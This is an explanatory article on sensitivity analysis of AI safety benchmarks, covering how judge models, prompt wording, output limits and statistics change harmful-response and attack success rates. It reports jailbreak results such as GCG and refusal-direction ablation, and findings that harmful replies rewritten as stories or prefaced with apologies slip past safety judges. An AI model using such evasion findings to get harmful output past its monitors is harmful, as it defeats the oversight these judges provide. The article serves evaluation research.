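# Sensitivity analysis of AI safety benchmark results: judge, output length, bootstrap count and choice of benchmark

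## What is a sensitivity analysis of a safety benchmark result?

A sensitivity analysis of an AI safety benchmark result checks whether the conclusion drawn from the result still holds when the evaluators change a choice they could reasonably have made differently. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test requests for a large language model, mostly requests the model should refuse, plus a procedure for scoring the replies. Evaluators usually report one percentage, after deciding which requests to send, how long a reply to allow, who or what judges whether a reply is harmful, and how to compute the uncertainty. Few of these decisions have a single right answer, so two teams can measure the same model and publish different numbers without either making a mistake.

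### From request to headline

In a hypothetical evaluation, evaluators send the same 400 harmful requests to two models, A and B. Each model whose safety they are measuring is a *target model*. Before sending the requests, they set each model's system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the rule for choosing each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the *output-length limit*, which is the maximum number of tokens the model may generate per response. A response that reaches the limit is cut off, sometimes just before the part that matters.

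Each reply then goes to a *judge*, which labels it harmful or safe. The judge can be a person, but people are expensive, so most teams use a trained classifier or a second language model. The *judge configuration* is the automated judge together with its prompt and settings. The *judge window* is the number of tokens of the reply that the judge receives, which can be fewer than the target model wrote.

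The judge labels 80 of A's replies harmful and 112 of B's. The *harmful-response rate* is therefore 20% for A and 28% for B, and the headline result is that B is less safe than A. When the requests are attacks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training), researchers call this rate the attack success rate. The standard formula for a proportion gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 24% for A and 24% to 32% for B. The gap between the models is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 14 points if one treats the two sets of replies as independent. A paired calculation would fit better because both models received the same requests, but it needs the labels for each request.

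A *specification* is one complete set of these choices, from the requests to the formula for the interval. The *primary specification* is the one that the evaluators name in advance as the source of the headline result. For comparison with the size of the example, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, put the typical public dataset at 100 to 500 harmful requests. HarmBench, a widely used dataset, has 400.

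### Four conclusions that can fail separately

"B answers 28% of harmful requests" is a claim about a level, and "B is worse than A" is a claim about a difference. A ranking puts several models in order. With only two models, it gives just the sign of the difference. If a third model, C, has 108 harmful replies (27%), the order of B and C depends on four requests, while A still looks clearly better than both. A threshold claim compares a level with a limit set in advance, as in "below 30%, so acceptable".

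Suppose the evaluators hand the same replies from A and B to three other judges, as invented as the first.

| Judge | A | B | Gap (points) | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 28% | 8 | |
| Stricter about what counts as harmful help | 10% | 14% | 4 | The level halves. B still ranks behind A, but the interval for the gap now includes zero. B stays under 30%. |
| Quicker to label a reply harmful | 25% | 33% | 8 | Gap and order hold. B is over the threshold. |
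| Misreads B's style of reply | 20% | 19% | −1 | The order reverses. B stays under 30%. |

An error that adds the same number of points to both models cancels out of the gap and can still sink a threshold claim. An error that hits one model does the most damage to comparisons. So the statement that a result "was robust to the choice of judge" means little until its authors name the conclusion they have in mind. (The threshold claim was shaky from the start, incidentally: B's original interval reaches 32%.)

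### What a confidence interval leaves out

The interval around B's 28% concerns one thing only, namely how far the rate might move if the evaluators drew another 400 requests from the same source and kept the model, the length limit and the judge as they were. Write θ(s) for the rate that specification s would give on an unlimited supply of such requests, and r(s) for the rate observed on the 400. If t is another defensible specification, then

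r(s) − θ(t) = [r(s) − θ(s)] + [θ(s) − θ(t)]

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of requests grows. The interval describes only this error. The second bracket is the dependence on choices, which is unaffected by the number of requests. With 40,000 requests, B's interval would narrow to between 27.6% and 28.4%, but B's result under the stricter judge would still be near 14%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, also captures only sampling error when it resamples only requests.

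Beyer and colleagues examine a 2024 comparison by Guan and colleagues of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 requests of StrongREJECT, another public benchmark. Under an automated judge, o1 responded safely to 87.5% of the requests and Claude to 78.9%, according to counts that Beyer and colleagues estimated from a figure. A significance test on those counts gives p ≈ 0.004. Under human labels, which Guan and colleagues had also collected, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the same test gives p ≈ 0.38. A 95% interval for the gap between the models, computed from the automated counts, runs from about 3 to 14 points and excludes the gap of roughly 2 points found under human labels.

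The tests treat the two models' replies as independent, so the p-values are approximate. The case also doesn't overturn the original paper. Beyer and colleagues consider its findings sound because Guan and colleagues also tested on larger internal datasets. But anyone who had only the automated labels and their interval would have been confident about a difference that the human labels barely show.

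### Where the choices enter

Judges are one of many sources of trouble. Beyer and colleagues, who study how well models resist attacks, divide the testing process into three stages (datasets, algorithms and evaluation) and look for noise in each.

Sampling error arises at the dataset stage. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, and some papers use subsets of only 40 or 50 requests, which makes the interval even wider. Confidence intervals don't capture other problems at this stage. Authors often don't document how they picked a subset. Some datasets include questions about drugs that are illegal in one country and legal in another, so developers can disagree about the right reply. A model whose training data resembled the test requests will also look safer than it is.

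The algorithms are the attacks and the software that runs them. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack, GCG, against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 HarmBench requests and changed only details that papers tend to omit, such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model's weights. Across five configurations with a system prompt, the attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without the system prompt, it was 47%. With 100 requests, chance could explain a difference of several percentage points between two configurations, but it is very unlikely to explain the drop from 77% in the reference configuration to 47%.

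In the evaluation stage, replies are sampled from the target model and judged. Most studies make the model choose its most probable next token every time, whereas deployed chatbots sample with some randomness. Some attacks get one attempt per request and others get many, and each extra attempt adds another reply that the judge could misclassify. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies will flag at least one of 50 independent safe replies about 40% of the time. Output length also has no agreed standard. Some teams fix how many tokens the model generates, and others fix how many the judge receives. Beyer and colleagues would prefer to judge the full reply.

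They also give reasons not to worry too much. A small dataset is enough when the effect is large, and machine learning has kept advancing on flawed metrics. They cite work by Salaudeen and Hardt in which improvements to image classifiers often carried over to a different dataset. That evidence is about which model is better, so it is much more reassuring for someone choosing between two defences than for someone deciding whether 28% is acceptable.

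### The same question, another defensible choice

Rerunning a benchmark with something changed is a sensitivity analysis only if the rerun addresses the same question. The most careful account of this comes from drug regulation, in the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from ICH, the international council that harmonises technical requirements for medicines. It starts from the *estimand*, a precise description of the effect that a trial is meant to estimate. A sensitivity analysis explores whether the inference still holds when the main analysis's assumptions fail or the data have limitations, and it has to target the same estimand. ICH calls other extra analyses, which help people understand the data more fully, "supplementary analysis" and gives them less weight.

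For models A and B, the estimand might be the difference in the share of such requests that draw usable harmful help, at default settings, with one reply per request. Relabelling the stored replies with a second judge that applies the same definition of harm is then a sensitivity analysis, because both judges measure the same quantity and at least one is wrong wherever they disagree. Restricting the comparison to, say, the 60 requests about weapons is a subgroup analysis. B's rate might be 10% on those requests and 28% overall, and both figures could be correct. How many harmless requests each model refuses is a separate question. It matters because a model can reach a harmful-response rate of zero by refusing everything, but the answer can't confirm or undermine the 8-point gap.

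In practice, swapping one judge for another can change part of the question as well as the instrument. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges and found that StrongREJECT gave consistently lower attack success rates, as they had expected from its stricter definition of a successful attack. Evaluators who never wrote down what they count as harmful cannot separate the two effects.

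Reporting a single specification can hide a result's fragility, but adding alternatives that aren't defensible can make a result look more fragile than it is. Beyer and colleagues included the run without a system prompt to show what happens when researchers ignore a developer's instructions to use one, so a sensitivity analysis of that experiment should exclude that run's 47% and report a range of 71% to 85%. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a dispute over the same point in political science. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that research in their field lacked robustness. Auspurg objected that many of the specifications had no good justification, some because they violated the regression's assumptions, and the estimates became more stable once most of the unjustified ones were removed.

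### Where the method comes from

*E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the FDA's edition of an international guideline, defines a trial as robust if alternative assumptions or analytic approaches do not substantially affect its main conclusions. Under the guideline, readers of a p-value or confidence interval should also consider what bias may have contributed to it. In economics, Leamer proposed a similar check in 1983, called extreme bounds analysis, which reports the smallest and largest estimates across specifications.

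The form of sensitivity analysis that benchmark evaluators can most easily copy comes from psychology. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced *multiverse analysis*, which means running the same analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce from the raw data. They applied it to a study of 275 women, which had reported that fertility during the menstrual cycle affected religiosity differently in single women and in women in relationships (p = 0.012). They listed other ways to define the fertile days, predict the next period, classify relationship status and exclude participants, taking these from the original team's publications where possible. That left 120 consistent combinations, seven of which gave p below 0.05.

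The original team's second study, with 502 women, did better, with 88 of 210 results significant. Much of the variation came from one ambiguous answer option, "dating or involved with only one partner", which the researchers could reword, so the grid of results helped them find a fixable problem as well as judge the result. Similarly, a benchmark team that traces its disagreements to one vague line in the judge's prompt can reword that line.

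At about the same time, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed identifying all reasonable specifications, plotting their results in order of size and testing them jointly. Their working paper, *Specification Curve*, reached a journal in 2020. Many later writers treat the two methods as one family. In a guide to this family, Short et al. (2026) observe that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory. The decision to cut replies off at 256 or 512 tokens fits that description.

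The psychologists who used this method reprocessed data they already had. Safety evaluators can do the same when they send stored replies to a new judge, but they have to run the target models again to test a longer output limit or a different benchmark.

A sensitivity analysis is still needed when the primary specification is pre-registered. Pre-registration, a dated public record of the analysis plan made before anyone sees the results, stops researchers from picking whichever specification gives the most flattering result. Steegen et al. point out that it still produces one result from one combination of choices, and does not show what the other reasonable combinations would have given.

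## How much does the result change with the judge?

Relabelling stored replies takes little effort, but "trying another judge" can mean running the same judge configuration again, rewording the prompt for the same judge model, or using a different judge model. If evaluators change two of these at once, they can't tell which one affected the result.

Every judge has to score the same replies. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 70,080 replies from four fairly small models under different random seeds and temperatures (temperature sets how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model takes the most probable one). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests drew a refusal in some replies but not others. If A and B answered the 400 requests again for each judge, some of the shift would come from changes in their replies.

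### Running the same judge again

A judge model can change its verdicts between runs even at temperature zero, the setting most evaluators use on the assumption that it makes verdicts repeatable. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this by asking 11 judge models which of two replies was safer. Mistral 8x7b gave the same verdict every time, while GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts between runs. The researchers attribute the changes partly to the software that serves the models, which processes requests in batches. The batch affects which low-level routines do the arithmetic. This changes the results only slightly, so a verdict flips only when the judge was almost evenly split.

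Other measurements fall in a similar range. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which covers general leaderboards, reports 0.13% for Claude Haiku and 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Headline rates change much less than individual verdicts, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's win rates (how often a judge prefers one model's replies) changed by less than one percentage point. In the example of A and B, a judge that changes 5% of its verdicts would relabel 20 of B's 400 replies. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the net change is typically four or five replies, or about 1 point. That is too small to close the 8-point gap between A and B, but it could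 reverse the order of B and the third model, C, which differ by only four replies.

Repeat runs also give evaluators a baseline for the other two changes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) counts how often identical runs disagree on each item and reports only the verdict changes in excess of that rate. Without such a baseline, a team that rewords its prompt once may blame the wording for verdict changes that would have happened anyway.

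### Rewording the prompt

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) kept the judge model fixed and varied its prompt. Six target models answered each of HarmBench's 400 requests once, at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled every reply under each of 12 judge prompts.

Zhang wrote 12 prompts that deliberately differed in two ways. With half of them, the judge had to break a reply into separate claims and assess each one, and with the rest it gave a single overall verdict. Half gave the judge an expert persona, and the rest only stated the task. There were three versions of each of the four combinations. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour.

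| Target model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Swing over 12 prompts (points) | Largest swing from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

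The last column compares only prompts with the same structure and the same approach to personas. Even among these, the wording can change the result a lot. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate was 20.3% when the judge's system prompt read "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% when it read "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

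The deliberate differences had smaller effects. Prompts that asked for an overall verdict gave an average rate of 13.6%, compared with 10.7% for the claim-by-claim prompts, and dropping the persona raised the average from 11.4% to 12.9%. For five of the six target models, the third version gave the highest rate in every combination. Zhang suggests that its wording changed how strict the judge was, but the experiment can't show why. It also can't show which prompt is closest to the truth, because it has no human labels.

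Rankings held up better than rates. Zhang compared them with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models. Six models form 15 pairs. If two rankings put C of those pairs in the same order and D in the opposite order, then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / 15

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The mean tau across Zhang's prompts was 0.89 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.96), which corresponds to slightly less than one pair in 15 out of order.

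The disagreements are mostly in the middle of the ranking. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 prompts, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest, though it tied with GPT-4.1 under one prompt. But GLM-5 and Sonnet changed places in 83.6% of the bootstrap resamples.

That figure counts a resample as a reversal if the order of the two models differs between any two prompts, so it tends to rise as researchers add prompts. It also reflects both the prompts' wording and the chance selection of requests in each resample. In the published rates, GLM-5 did worse than Sonnet under nine prompts, tied under one and did better under two. GPT-4.1 did not do worse than Kimi K2.5 under any prompt, yet the reversal figure for that pair is 55.8%.

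### How much of the 24 points is wording?

A swing is the maximum minus the minimum, so adding a prompt can widen it but never narrow it. Zhang would probably have reported a larger swing with 50 prompts and a smaller one with three. The average difference between two prompts doesn't have this problem. For DeepSeek V3, Zhang's rates give an average difference of 10.4 points, which is still larger than the gap between A and B but less than half the headline swing.

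The type of request matters even more. Copyright requests, which ask for the text of books or songs, make up 100 of the 400 requests. The share of them that the judge labelled harmful varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, and no other category varied by more than 5.4. Averaged over the six target models, the overall rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, a difference of 11.9 points. Copyright requests account for up to 9.9 of those points, since they are a quarter of the total. By the same arithmetic, the rate for the other 300 requests combined varied by at most 3.5 points.

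This split is approximate because Zhang's tables don't fully agree. Weighting the category averages by size gives a mean harmful-response rate of 9.4%, but the rates by model average 12.2%. Zhang also dropped the 4.6% of verdicts where the judge's output was unreadable. The appendix checks whether dropping them mattered, but it starts from a swing of 6.4 points for GLM-5, compared with 18.6 in the main results, so it seems to use data from a different part of the study.

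*HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, scores copyright requests with a program rather than a language model. The program compares chunks of the reply with chunks of the original text and looks for close matches. *HarmBench* uses this method because it is hard to distinguish an attempt to reproduce a song from a text inspired by it. Zhang's definition of harm doesn't help with that distinction either, since it was written for information that enables an act.

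A team that follows HarmBench's own scoring procedure should therefore expect wording to matter much less than the headline result suggests. The full effect applies when a language-model judge scores every reply.

The stable results are limited evidence that the judge is consistent. Harassment requests showed no swing because the judge found no harmful replies to them under any prompt. GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 also had low rates of harmful replies throughout, so their small swings don't show that the judge would be consistent on a model that complied more often.

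### Replacing the judge model

Zhang also tried three judge models but gave them different prompts, which may explain some or all of the difference in their results. Sonnet received four claim-by-claim prompts, MiniMax M2 received four overall-verdict prompts, and GLM-5 received the third version of every combination. GLM-5 labelled 14.2% of replies harmful, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2, but the third versions had also produced the highest rates with Sonnet.

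The single-judge results allow a fairer comparison because the prompts can be matched. Sonnet's rates average 17.0% on the four prompts that GLM-5 received and 11.6% on the four that MiniMax M2 received. In each case, Sonnet's rate of harmful labels was about 3 percentage points higher than the other judge's.

*MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety testing, reports a cleaner swap of judges. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 received the same prompt and the same 190 items. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of the items as full compliance with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. They disagreed about full compliance on only 14 items, but GPT-4o was the judge that applied the label each time. Because the disagreements all ran in the same direction, they added up to a difference of 7.4 points instead of cancelling out.

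Changing the judge sometimes has little effect on the result. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) proposes a defence and tests it against three attacks, first with GPT-4o-mini as judge and then with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the same scoring instructions. The judges agreed on 92% to 95% of replies. The share of replies judged harmful rose from 0%, 0% and 2% with the first judge to 4%, 5% and 7% with the second. The second set of rates still supports the claim that the defence works, but it would contradict a claim that two of the attacks never succeed.

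*Pinned and Still Unstable* directly compares repeat runs with judge swaps, though again on general leaderboards. Of 15 pairs of models with an expected order, 12 kept that order in every repeat run of the main judge, but only 8 kept it under every judge.

### Eight evaluators and one set of replies

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of judges in safety testing. It reviews 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

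They then collected eight evaluators from this literature. One checks for a list of refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a successful attack. Three are classifiers, and four are GPT-4o with different prompts. All eight judged the same 2,080 replies, which two older Llama models gave to 520 requests from the AdvBench dataset under two attacks. One author also labelled the 1,040 replies to the GCG attack by hand, without seeing the automated verdicts.

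| Evaluator | GCG, Llama 2 | GCG, Llama 3 | Refusal-direction ablation, Llama 2 | Refusal-direction ablation, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 66.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o, four prompts | 4.4–6.3% | 4.6–6.2% | 86.5–91.5% | 90.4–97.1% |

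Refusal-direction ablation was far more successful than GCG under all eight evaluators, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points depending on the evaluator.

The comparison of the two Llama models under GCG is much weaker. The models are within a point of each other on six evaluators, and the human labels show little difference. The HarmBench classifier makes Llama 2 look more vulnerable, and OpenAI Moderation makes Llama 3 look more vulnerable. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remains statistically significant after Wan and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons, so there is little evidence that these two evaluators reliably give opposite results. But a team using only OpenAI Moderation would have found a significant difference that the human labels don't support.

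The two classifiers made different kinds of errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 replies that the human annotator considered harmful, and 14 of those answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the annotator did not consider harmful, and the phrase list identified 32 of them as refusals. OpenAI Moderation is given the reply without the request, so a refusal that mentions a bomb can look like violent content.

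High overall agreement can hide disagreement on the replies that decide the rate. The eight evaluators were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 GCG replies, mostly because so many were obviously harmless. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the annotator had labelled harmful.

The cutoff used to turn a judge's score into a label can also change the result. One GPT-4o prompt used a harm scale from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. A second prompt used a scale from 0 to 10, and the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% whatever the cutoff, because most scores were at the two ends of the scale.

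Judges disagree far more in vulnerability scanners, which are programs that run many attacks and count the successes. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compared the default evaluators of one scanner, Garak, with the language model Grok 4.1 across 25 attack categories. The default evaluators mostly follow fixed rules such as keyword matching. They disagreed with Grok on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories and on more than half in six.

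Much of this reflects poor rules in the default evaluators. Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a reference, after finding that it agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 replies. In the 22 flagged categories, the default evaluators matched the reference 72% of the time and Grok 89%. In one category, the default evaluator disagreed with Grok on 97% of replies and matched the reference on 2%. That is a good reason to replace the rule, but it is weak evidence of how much the result would vary between two competent judges. The rules matched the reference more often than Grok did in four of the 22 categories, so a language model isn't automatically the better choice.

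### When the way a reply is written changes the verdict

Writing style can make a judge err more often on one model than on another. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, in other styles. A human annotator confirmed that the rewriting changed almost none of the labels.

The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% when they read like stories. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful replies when they read like stories, but it labelled more of the safe replies harmful. Bullet points made little difference to any of the four.

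The HarmBench classifier also labelled 22% of the safe replies harmful in their original form and 14% when they were written as stories. Suppose models A and B both gave harmful replies to 30% of requests, A in ordinary prose and B as stories. If all these error rates carried over, A would score about 42% and B about 29%, and the whole 13-point gap would come from style. The real figures would differ, since Eiras and colleagues tested only 50 harmful and 50 safe replies.

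Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that apologies can also bias judges. They added an apologetic opening to a reply and asked each judge which version was safer. The rest of the reply was unchanged, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, while Command R favoured the original by 49. When the judges compared replies from two different models, adding the apology to one model's replies shifted its win rate by up to 15 points.

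Swapping the order of the two replies had an even larger effect, up to 29 points, but this can't affect a judge that sees one reply at a time. Padding a reply without changing its meaning changed win rates by less than 2.5 points. Neither the larger judges nor those that agreed most with humans were consistently more resistant to these effects. Both studies date from March 2025, so current judges may do better.

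### What a change of judge threatens, and which second judge to choose

Absolute rates are the most sensitive to the choice of judge, and claims that a model meets a threshold depend on them. With a limit of 30%, DeepSeek V3 would pass under seven of Zhang's prompts and fail under five. When the difference between two models is large, its direction is much more reliable than its size. DeepSeek V3 had a higher rate than GPT-4.1 under every prompt, but the gap ranged from 10 to 32 percentage points.

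Rankings can change when models have similar scores. In Zhang's published rates, no pair with an average gap above 4 points changed order, so B would probably still look worse than A after a rewording, though the gap might not stay at 8 points or B under 30%. A different judge model is more likely to change the ranking, because its errors may fall mostly on one of the two models.

Changing the judge is a hard test of a result only if the new judge makes different mistakes. HarmBench comes with a second classifier, built on a model from another family but trained on half of the main classifier's examples. On the human-labelled replies, the main classifier made 41 errors and the second made 51, with 26 of them shared. If the errors had been independent, about four would have coincided. HarmBench treats the overlap as small enough for its purpose, which was to let researchers develop attacks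 without training against the final judge. The overlap is large for a sensitivity analysis, since two judges trained on the same labels can agree because they make the same mistakes.

For A and B, a good second judge would therefore come from a different model family than the first, with different training data and, where possible, opposite known weaknesses. If the first tends to miss misinformation, the second should be good at catching it. The second judge should also not be one of the models under test, as Sonnet was when it judged its own replies in Zhang's experiment. MUSE rejected GPT-4o as a judge partly because it was also a target.

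Using a judge with a different definition of harm shows whether the ranking depends on the definition. Wan and colleagues distinguish between doing what a request asked and producing something that could cause harm. An obviously absurd fake news story may do the first without the second. If B looks worse than A under both definitions, the ranking doesn't depend on which one is used. If B looks worse under only one, both judges may be right, and the evaluators should report each result with its definition. When judges that share a definition disagree, evaluators need human labels to find out which one is wrong.

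## When judges disagree, which result should be believed?

Suppose one judge gives model B a harmful-response rate of 28% and another, using the same definition of harm, gives it 19%. The disagreement alone doesn't show which figure to believe. The first judge may be flagging harmless replies, the second may be missing harmful ones, or both. To find out, people have to read and label replies from this evaluation.

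### Why a vote among judges settles little

Adding more judges and taking a majority vote is cheaper, but it helps less when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. If the judges had made their errors independently, at the same individual rates, their majority vote would have been about 94% accurate. It was 72.0% accurate, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

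The models often got the same questions wrong. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli measured a correlation (ρ) of 0.39 between judges, so nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges can't raise the equivalent number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

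Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem on safety data, where judges picked the better of two replies. Ten judges (five small open models with two prompts each) were worth 2.9 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was worth 1.4, even though the models come from three companies. The panel's majority vote was right on 68% of the 300 pairs, slightly below the 71% its members averaged individually.

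A second judge from another company may share many of the first judge's mistakes. On a general benchmark, Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. A panel mixing the two kinds gave the most independent information, but it was slightly less accurate on that benchmark than the three frontier judges alone (91.5% against 93.3%) because the small models make more mistakes.

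Adding judges also does not increase the sample size. Ten judges scoring 400 replies produce 4,000 verdicts, but the sample is still 400 replies. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that counted every vote separately with one that counted each pair once, using samples of 100 pairs from one category. In 28% of the samples, only the test that counted every vote found a significant difference.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

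Once people have labelled some replies, evaluators can measure three properties of a judge:

- The *true positive rate* (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels harmful.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of safe replies that the judge labels harmful.
- *Precision* is the share of the replies labelled harmful that really are harmful.

"Really harmful" here means harmful according to the human labels, under a written definition.

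Let p be the true harmful-response rate and q the rate that the judge reports. Harmful replies make up a share p of the total, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. Safe replies make up the remaining 1 − p, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

q = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)

This is the same as q = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·p, so

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The correction requires a judge whose TPR is higher than its FPR, because if a judge flags harmful and safe replies equally often, q is the same whatever the true rate is.

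The formula gives very different answers for models A and B depending on whether the judge treats them alike.

| Assumed judge errors | A | B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reported rates) | 20% | 28% | 8 |
| TPR 0.90 and FPR 0.05 for both | 17.6% | 27.1% | 9.4 |
| The same, but FPR 0.15 on B's replies | 17.6% | 17.3% | −0.3 |

In the second row, both corrected rates are lower than the reported ones, but correction can also raise a rate. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. When few replies are harmful, there are many safe replies to flag by mistake and few harmful ones to miss. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when 33% of replies are actually harmful.

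The corrected gap is larger than the reported one. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both models, subtracting one model's equation from the other's gives

q_B − q_A = (TPR − FPR)·(p_B − p_A)

Equal error rates therefore shrink the gap, here by a factor of 0.85, but can't reverse it as long as the judge is better than chance. In the third row, the judge wrongly flags about 50 of B's safe replies and about 16 of A's, and this difference of about 33 replies accounts for the whole reported gap. If the FPR on B were slightly higher, the true order would be the reverse of the reported one.

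### When the judge is worse at judging one model

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models, although on a test of knowledge rather than safety. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions more accurately than Qwen 2.5 7B, by 4.8 percentage points. Mistral Large, acting as judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 17 points. The judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma were barely better than chance.

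Correcting both models with a shared pair of error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, so a small difference between the two magnifies any mismatch between the assumed and real error rates. With separate error rates for each model, the result was no longer confidently wrong, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

PPI++, a different method, did better. It starts with the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's rates on all the replies and on that sample. The weaker the judge, the smaller the adjustment. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points. No correction can make up for a judge this poor, and Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases.

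For A and B, this means labelling replies from both models and estimating the judge's errors separately for each. Labels from A alone would show the FPR of 0.05 on A but not the FPR of 0.15 on B.

The labels also bring uncertainty of their own. If n is the number of replies that the judge scored, and people labelled m₀ safe replies and m₁ harmful ones to measure its errors, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

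[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Only the first term shrinks when the judge scores more replies. With 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval for B in the second row of the table is about 20% to 34%. The original interval, 24% to 32%, was narrower only because it ignored the judge's errors. Most of B's replies are safe, so most of the added uncertainty comes from the FPR, and labelling more safe replies would help more than labelling more harmful ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten replies of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two kinds.

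The correction fails when the judge flags nothing, because with q = 0 the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge found no defects in automated agents that handle customers' transactions, while human reviewers confirmed 23. A harmful-response rate of 0% therefore needs to be checked against human labels at least as much as a rate of 28% does.

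### Correcting by precision alone

Researchers who study attacks often use a simpler correction, multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) used it in *A Coin Flip for Safety* to argue that judges' errors inflate many published success rates.

They ran five attack methods against four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. The StrongREJECT judge screened the replies, and people labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272. That makes 6,642 in total, the figure in the conference abstract; the 6,442 in the introduction appears to be a slip. People considered 1,437 of these replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches 78% to that count, but the two percentages seem to have been swapped.)

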